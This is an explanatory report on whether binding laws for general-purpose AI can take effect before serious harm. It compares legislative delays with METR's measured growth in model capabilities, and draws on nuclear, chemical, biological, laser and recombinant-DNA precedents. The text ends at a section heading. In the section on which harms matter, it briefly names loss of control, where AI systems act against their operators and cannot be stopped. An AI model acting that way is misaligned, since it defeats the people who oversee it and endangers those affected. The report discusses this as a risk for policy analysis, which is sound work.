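# Can binding rules for general-purpose AI be written in time to prevent serious harm?

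## What it means for a rule to arrive in time

General-purpose AI refers to models and systems that can do so many kinds of task that nobody can list all their uses, or the harms they might do, when building them. For example, a single model behind ChatGPT or Claude can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones, and governments have begun to write laws for these models. Judging whether those laws can take effect before the models cause serious harm requires comparing dates, and some terms need defining first.

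Rules for general-purpose AI are hard to draft because it has so many uses. Someone who writes a safety rule for lifts knows what a lift does and how it fails, and can specify a test for the cable. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, compare an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine it drives. A rule meant to prevent harm has to predict the harm, and a rule that covers so many applications easily restricts harmless uses too. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, adds that a model used in many sectors at once is hard to evaluate, and that it is hard to say whether the developer, the firm that built a product on it, or the user is responsible for it.

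Legislators can avoid this problem by writing a separate law for each use. In 2025, American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, many on specific uses such as deepfakes and biased decision software. A law on deepfakes at least starts from a known harm, whereas rules for frontier developers apply to the company that makes the model, before anyone knows which use will go wrong.

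### From a principle to an enforced duty

The duty to report serious incidents, for example, starts as a principle that developers should be open about accidents. Every company can endorse that principle, and no outsider could show that a company had broken it.

A rule is codified once its text settles who must do what, specifically enough for a third party to tell whether they did it. An invented but typical rule would require any company that has trained a model with more than a stated amount of computation to notify a named agency within fifteen days of learning that the model caused, or nearly caused, a death or a major break-in to someone else's computers. Most of the work goes into writing that one requirement, because the drafters have to choose the amount, define "nearly", and decide what counts as "learning".

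If a company adopts this text as a pledge, or a standards body publishes it, the text is soft law, which sets an expectation but carries no legal penalty. It becomes a binding rule when a legislature backs it with a sanction. California did this for the reporting duty with SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. According to Curl and Rozenshtein's summary, both laws require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties.

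After a rule is adopted, there is usually a phase-in before its duties take effect. During this time, the agency hires people to read companies' reports, and the companies work out who will file them. Legislators can also extend the phase-in after the vote. Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by automated systems in May 2024, but by March 2026 the state had delayed its provisions until at least June 2026, about 25 months after enactment.

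Enforcement begins on the first day the agency can pursue a company for a missing report. The rule delay is the time from the first formal proposal, usually the introduction of a bill, to that day. If the hypothetical reporting duty spends nine months in the legislature and takes nine more to phase in, its rule delay is 18 months. The rule delay does not measure whether the agency ever uses its power or whether any developer behaves differently because of it.

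A binding rule places a duty on a company. Developers also write rules for the model itself, sometimes called a constitution, and train the model to follow them, but no court can fine a model, and the company can change those rules whenever it likes.

### Before the harm or after it

A rule made in advance, such as a licence requirement or a compulsory test before release, applies before anything has gone wrong. Under liability law, someone who has been harmed sues, and a court may order the developer to pay. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also prevents some harm, since a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care now. Liability also has a timing advantage, because ordinary negligence law already exists and needs no new bill.

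Liability after the fact works least well in the worst cases, because damages do little for people who have died and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Curl and Rozenshtein judge advance rules more valuable where harm is hard to reverse, or happens so fast that a later remedy would come too late to matter. They also note that developers are the first to bear the cost of complying with an advance rule, which they typically pass on to customers, while the harm from waiting falls first on victims, who then have to win compensation through a slow and uncertain process. But courts and lawmakers who respond to actual harms can learn from them, and are less likely to forbid the wrong thing.

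Incident reporting doesn't fit neatly into either category. Curl and Rozenshtein class it as a response because it begins only after an incident. But the duty to report must be in force before the incident, and a report of a near miss may allow someone to prevent actual harm.

### Which harms

People who want these rules want to prevent different harms. One is misuse that kills many people, typically with a biological or chemical weapon that a model helped someone make. Another is a large cyberattack, for instance on a power grid. A third is loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them. The last is widespread social harm, such as mass unemployment, power concentrated in a few firms, or loss of trust in information.

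Researchers disagree about how near the extreme cases are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people" or the overthrow of a government within six months. The magazine treats this timeline as an outlier. It reports that most of the worried researchers expect such risks in a few years rather than a few months, and that many of the premises behind their forecasts remain hotly contested.

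These harms need not all have the same deadline. Some lesser harms are already occurring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that Xavier summarises, lists scams, blackmail and non-consensual imagery among them, though systematic data on how common or severe they are is limited. A rule against those can only limit further damage. When a social harm develops slowly, a law that takes effect in the third year of a ten-year decline can still prevent most of the harm it was meant to prevent. A cyberattack on infrastructure may be over in hours, so a rule that takes effect the week after is too late to prevent that attack.

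### The test

Call *R* the day on which a risk becomes concrete enough to write a rule about, *H* the day of the first serious harm, and *D* the rule delay. The rule is in time if

*D* < *H* − *R*

This assumes that somebody proposes the rule on day *R*. If legislators wait *w* months first, the condition becomes *w* + *D* < *H* − *R*. With a rule delay of 18 months and a first disaster 24 months after the risk became clear, they have less than six months to decide.

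*H* becomes known only when it is too late to be useful, so for any harm that has not yet happened, the right-hand side is a forecast. *R* is a matter of judgment. Early on, drafters do not know what to write, and by the time they know, the technology may have become hard to steer. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench weak or badly aimed rules and waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

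A rule can also pass the test and still fit the technology poorly, because the technology changed while the bill was in committee. Scholars call this mismatch between law and technology the pacing problem, and for AI it can be roughly quantified.

### Eighteen months on METR's scale

The number comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50%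 time horizon. If that horizon is two hours, the model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though agents usually finish much faster than people do.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 (March 2023) managed tasks of about 4 minutes, o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months.

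Published doubling times depend on where the count starts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Poleg's *Old/New* reports METR's later fit as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days, a little over four months, since 2023. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That last figure is secondhand, but it is close to the others for recent years.

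If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*) over a rule delay of *D* months. For the reporting duty, which has a delay of 18 months, the factor is about 6 if the doubling time is seven months and about 23 if it is four months. If the best model could do one-hour tasks on the day a legislator introduced the bill, then on the day the duty became enforceable the best model could do six-hour tasks in the first case and tasks of nearly three working days in the second.

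| Rule delay | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 4 months | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 23 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 102 times |
| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |

Small differences in *d* outweigh everything else by the bottom row, so the three-year figures aren't reliable as predictions. The doubling time may also change. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, mostly because of help from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much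 of this on trust. If growth in the time horizon sped up similarly, and *d* fell from four months to two halfway through an 18-month delay, the factor would be about 108 instead of 23.

### How far to trust the number

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether it was completed, but most jobs are messier. In the November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

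Measurements at the top of the scale are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. METR (2026) released the suite in January and added a warning on 8 May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A law that used this test as its trigger would therefore have had no reliable measurements above 16 hours after a little over three months, and METR didn't release longer tasks until November.

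Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that the chart misleads about real work. From the companies' own data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. A constant gap of that size matters less here than it seems to, because it equals about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and doesn't change the growth during a rule delay. Naam's more damaging claim is that the real-world figure also grew far more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026.

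OpenAI's own numbers only partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate doubled in under seven months. Perhaps the length of task agents can sometimes complete is growing quickly while their reliability improves slowly. This difference matters to legislators because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs less reliability than an employer does.

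Harm also doesn't grow in proportion to task length, because it depends on who has access, what safeguards the developer has built, and how well potential targets defend themselves, often with the same models. The growth factor measures only how much models change before the rule arrives, and that change affects some wordings more than others. In the hypothetical reporting duty, the clause about a death or a major break-in will mean the same thing whatever models can do by then. The training computation threshold, which decides who has to report at all, is more likely to become outdated. Xavier notes that substantial recent gains have come from work done after the main training run and from extra computation when the model answers, so a company could stay below the threshold with a model far more capable than the drafters had in mind.

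## Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, 1945 to 1998

Governments have written binding rules before for technologies that were still changing. The best-documented attempts are treaties on weapons that come from dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas. These treaties bind states, whereas AI laws mostly bind companies, so the treaties' delays don't directly predict how long AI rules will take. But the treaties do show what caused those delays, which was seldom the drafting.

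### A single owner for the world's uranium

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but he had mainly raised the suspicion that he was a security risk.

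American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and by December the Soviet Union had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position. The committee passed the problem to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as their scientific guide. They took about two months to produce a detailed plan, finishing by mid-March.

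*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejects a ban on the bomb policed only by inspectors. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material are the same process for much of the way, so a country that has promised to make only fuel already has most of what it needs to break the promise. Rivals who fear this have a reason to cheat first. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. A single uranium plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on people as well as meters, and good scientists wouldn't want the job. In an early version of the pacing problem, an agency that only inspects would also fall behind the science, because its inspectors couldn't look for a process they had never heard of.

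The consultants therefore proposed giving the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safe reactors under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because an inspector who found anyone else refining uranium would not have to guess at their motives. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. It would also keep redrawing the boundary between dangerous and safe activities, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes might shift in either direction.

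The consultants expected the authority to hand out "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such fuel is technically possible. Had governments adopted the plan at once, they would have written this mistake into international law, and the authority would have had to use its power to redraw the boundary almost immediately.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

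President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme, but left more of the mining to private firms and added punishments that no country could veto. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, he defended these punishments by arguing that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would leave too little time for a long debate in the Security Council, where any of the five great powers could veto action.

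Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons outright. Countries that had them would destroy them within three months, and governments would consider how to check compliance only after the ban took effect. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed "a debate in name only", because neither side changed its position in six months. On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and it had failed by early 1947.

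The two sides disagreed most sharply about the order of the steps. Baruch wanted controls first and disarmament last, with an early survey of every country's uranium. The Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and facilities while the United States went on making bombs, and the Americans could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that Moscow could bargain only with information about its research and its uranium supply, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to go ahead. Gromyko wanted disarmament first, so the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it had any way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building some.

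The veto received more attention in the debate than it deserved. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported in 1946 that delegates were privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious remedy would be war, which no Security Council vote could prevent. But Baruch had told the public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

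Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a deal very much. American forces in Europe were shrinking, and Washington saw the bomb as its answer to Soviet troops. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

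The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was close. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was among the many who expected a much longer monopoly and so felt little urgency. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved the plan. They think only radically different circumstances could have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. They also caution that this is a single case and that a large enough shock might have changed the outcome. With no agreement in place, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from a combined total of fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

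### Settling for inspection

Governments then settled for a more modest plan. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they didn't divert it to weapons. The resulting International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in July 1957, owned no mines, ran no enrichment plants, and could inspect only where a state had agreed to it, often as a condition of getting a reactor or fuel from abroad.

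The Non-Proliferation Treaty made such inspections a general requirement. Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had joined the United States in testing bombs. The treaty let these five countries keep their weapons because they had exploded one before 1 January 1967, and in return they promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear materials, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

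A member state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and where. Inspectors check these accounts against the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had similarly called for danger signals that would come early enough for other nations to act.

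President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. It is hard to say how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves, since American and Soviet protection also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq joined but broke the treaty by running a weapons programme at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA did not agree on wider inspection powers until 1997, and these bind only the states that accept them.

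### Germs, gas and the problem of the unknown chemical

Governments acted early against poison gas but worded their ban too narrowly. At The Hague in 1899, they promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches, which allowed Germany to argue that it had fired no projectile. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas or bacteria in war, however they were delivered, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to reply in kind.

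In 1968 Britain proposed handling biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, because agreement on them looked easier. President Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal the next year. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, make or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the suspected member may hold a veto.

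The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, which used a civilian pharmaceutical business as cover, came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the military cause only in 1992. The convention therefore did little to restrain the largest programme it covered, and the United States had abandoned its own before anyone signed. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it expected inspections to expose drug companies' secrets without catching violators.

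The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer and has far stronger checks. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from a body in The Hague visit both the weapons sites and the civilian plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

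The Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with the constant invention of new chemicals, a problem that anyone writing rules for AI will recognise. It does so through a definition that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Because the definition depends on purpose, the ban already covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

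Inspectors can't work from purpose alone, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a country may keep no more than a tonne of them in total for research and protection. Schedule 2 includes ingredients with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year must declare it. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, but using it as a weapon still breaches the convention.

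Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and one of the chemists revealed their existence in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. The agents were still not on the convention's schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The general-purpose criterion already made them illegal as weapons, but plants had no routine duty to declare them until members added them to Schedule 1. That change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

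An AI law could similarly combine a broad, fixed duty with a compute threshold that an agency can revise. However, the type and amount of a chemical usually give some clue to its owner's purpose, whereas inspecting a general-purpose model's file doesn't reveal its intended use. The same model might help a biology student or a poisoner.

### Lasers banned before armies used them

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when such weapons were under development. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered doctors and weapons experts to describe the injuries, which no treatment could reverse. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for export and the US Army had a portable one close to production. Diplomats adopted a protocol banning such weapons that October,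 and the US Army cancelled its laser the same autumn. The protocol entered into force in July 1998.

The ban on blinding lasers offers the best evidence that governments can act before harm occurs, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Everyone could imagine the injury without having seen it. The weapon offered little that a rifle didn't, so no army had to give up much, and no large industry depended on it. The drafters also limited the ban to lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep rangefinders and target markers, which can damage eyes by accident. Still, the protocol took about 12 years from the first suggestion to entry into force, and it arrived in time largely because armies were in no hurry to adopt the weapon.

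### How long the treaties took

| Rule | First capability or use | First proposal | Adopted or opened for signature | In force | Delay from proposal | Verification | Harm before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1945 | 1946 | Never | Never | None possible | Ownership and inspection (planned) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| IAEA | 1945 | 1953 | 1956 | 1957 | 3½ years | Inspection by consent | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
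| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 11 years | IAEA inspections | The same, and five countries with the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | First World War | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 6½ years | None | Japanese germ attacks in China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1972 | 1993 | 1997 | 25 years | Declarations and inspections | First World War; Iraq's attacks on Iranians and Kurds |
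| Blinding-laser protocol | 1980s | 1986 | 1995 | 1998 | 12 years | None | No wide use |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The chemical row begins with a Soviet-bloc draft of 1972, but counting from the Hague promise of 1899 would make the delay 98 years. On any reasonable count, the delays are longer than the 18 months assumed for the hypothetical AI reporting duty. Ratification alone was slow. After diplomats had settled the texts, the IAEA's statute took another 9 months to come into effect, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51.

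Treaties with stronger checks didn't always take longer to agree. The laser protocol has no inspectors, yet it took nearly twice as long as the biological convention. But the two treaties with compulsory inspections took 11 and 25 years, and the biological convention, which governments agreed faster than any of the others except the IAEA's statute, failed to stop the largest secret biological weapons programme.

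### When a technology can be controlled

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why nuclear inspections succeeded and biological ones never began. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, a country needs close inspection to know whether its rival is cheating. When the technology is widely used, close inspection reveals far more than the treaty covers, including other weapons and trade secrets. Governments can usually cope with one of these difficulties, but if they face both, they cannot allow the inspections that would make the treaty believable.

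| | Used in few places | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft, laser weapons |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with close inspection or a narrow scope: nuclear material, chemical weapons | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology after 1953 |

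A civilian nuclear power programme is hard to tell from a weapons programme, but it is confined to a few isolated plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but raised no concern about the rest of their defences. Civilian biotechnology is also hard to tell from a weapons programme, and it is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as the one exception in this category, and regard its lack of verification as support for their theory.

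They also found that a technology can move between categories, which affects when governments should act. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. A few years later the military missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Waiting helped in this case because American intelligence could now tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks of the 1970s. Satellites, however, became harder to tell apart from weapons. Early satellites were few and easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit but set up no inspections to enforce the ban. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck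 it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe test their theory on all 24 weapon technologies that fit their definition, which is better than picking a few convenient cases. They split the technologies by period into 29 cases and sorted these into categories themselves. But only five cases fall in the worst category, and some of the negotiations over those five had other reasons to fail. Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics and the balance of power also matter, and claim only that the technology has an effect of its own.

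### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers often use the early nuclear years as a guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe see similarities in the rapid science, the rivalry between great powers, and officials who knew that the technology was powerful without knowing what it would do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and finds that most researchers treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning, although some have revived its idea of international control. According to the review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from wartime secrecy that key ideas in AI would leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and that rivals would stay close behind. A developer that left safety work until just before it reached a powerful system would then have very little time to do it.

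AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons, and most of the differences make it harder to control. Governments paid for and owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most AI. Nuclear energy had no proven commercial value in 1946, whereas AI already earns money across the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that delegates in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while the dangers of AI may not be as visible before governments try to control it. A country that can reliably strike back also gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

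AI also has no close equivalent to uranium, a physical material that inspectors can weigh. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours. Proposals for verifying AI agreements often start with advanced chips, the nearest equivalent, because a few factories make the best ones and developers need many thousands of them to train a leading model. But the same chips run ordinary business software, and physical measurements like those used for uranium would not show what a data centre has trained.

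Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their worst category, and think international limits on military AI will fail even after its uses become clear, because inspection conflicts with secrecy. That forecast goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their study leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is what much of military AI does. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

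The argument is also about rival states, so it is weaker for a government regulating companies on its own territory. A national regulator can demand documents and send in inspectors without exposing military secrets to an enemy. Inspections could still expose a company's trade secrets, but the chemical industry had the same worry in the 1990s, and negotiators addressed it by limiting what inspectors could see.

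## Rules for gene splicing and gene editing, 1974 to today

Biology offers a more encouraging precedent than diplomacy. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments that nobody had yet shown to be dangerous, and 23 months later the United States had rules for the field. People who want early rules for AI often cite the episode, and the organisers of a 2017 meeting on AI principles chose Asilomar, the California conference centre where the biologists had met. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), by the researcher Katja Grace, examines whether the success story is true. Much of it is, but biologists and governments have struggled to repeat the success.

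### A pause before any harm

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining pieces of DNA from different organisms and putting the result into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA as the cell divides. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way of doing this in 1973. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer worried that a spliced gene might spread this way, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

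The academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, answered with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would splice DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that bacteria could copy. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that it was acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signatories, so the pause would also limit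 the research of people who had asked for it.

Nobody could enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A pause like this delays the earliest possible harm, which gives people more time to draft a rule.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

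| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Adding drug resistance to a virulent human pathogen | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

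Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels and had to wait. They included cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The participants had particular confidence in bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside a laboratory, which they thought might make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. NIH did not certify the first such strain until December 1976. The participants also expected that they had misjudged some of the risks, so Berg and colleagues recommended starting with strict precautions and tightening or loosening them as evidence came in.

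### Grant money as the sanction

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Congress had passed no law, but NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, and most American laboratories doing this work depended on those grants. The condition still applies. NIH (2026) also requires institutions to report significant accidents within 30 days and some exposures immediately. The new state laws place similar reporting requirements on AI developers.

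The guidelines changed what scientists did. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat gene for insulin, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Private firms didn't have to follow the guidelines, and NIH could only invite them to. Boyer had co-founded one such firm, Genentech, two months before the guidelines came out. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to a British military laboratory, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for it. Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, and Genentech succeeded first.

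One city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass rules that applied to universities and companies alike. Harvard's plans for a new laboratory alarmed the city council, which halted the riskier work in July 1976 and asked a panel of residents to study it. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council made those rules law in February 1977, seven months after the halt.

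Members of Congress tried to do the same for the whole country, introducing more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission that would license laboratories, while the main House bill would have extended the NIH rules to private firms. The sponsors disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules such as Cambridge's, a question that has returned with AI. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, with new evidence to support them. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly turn into an epidemic germ. Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without human help. Kennedy dropped his support for his own bill that autumn, and the House bill never reached a vote.

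NIH relaxed the guidelines for the same reasons, starting with a revision that took effect in January 1979. Its own scientists had by then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments did not need advance approval.

### How much credit the rules deserve

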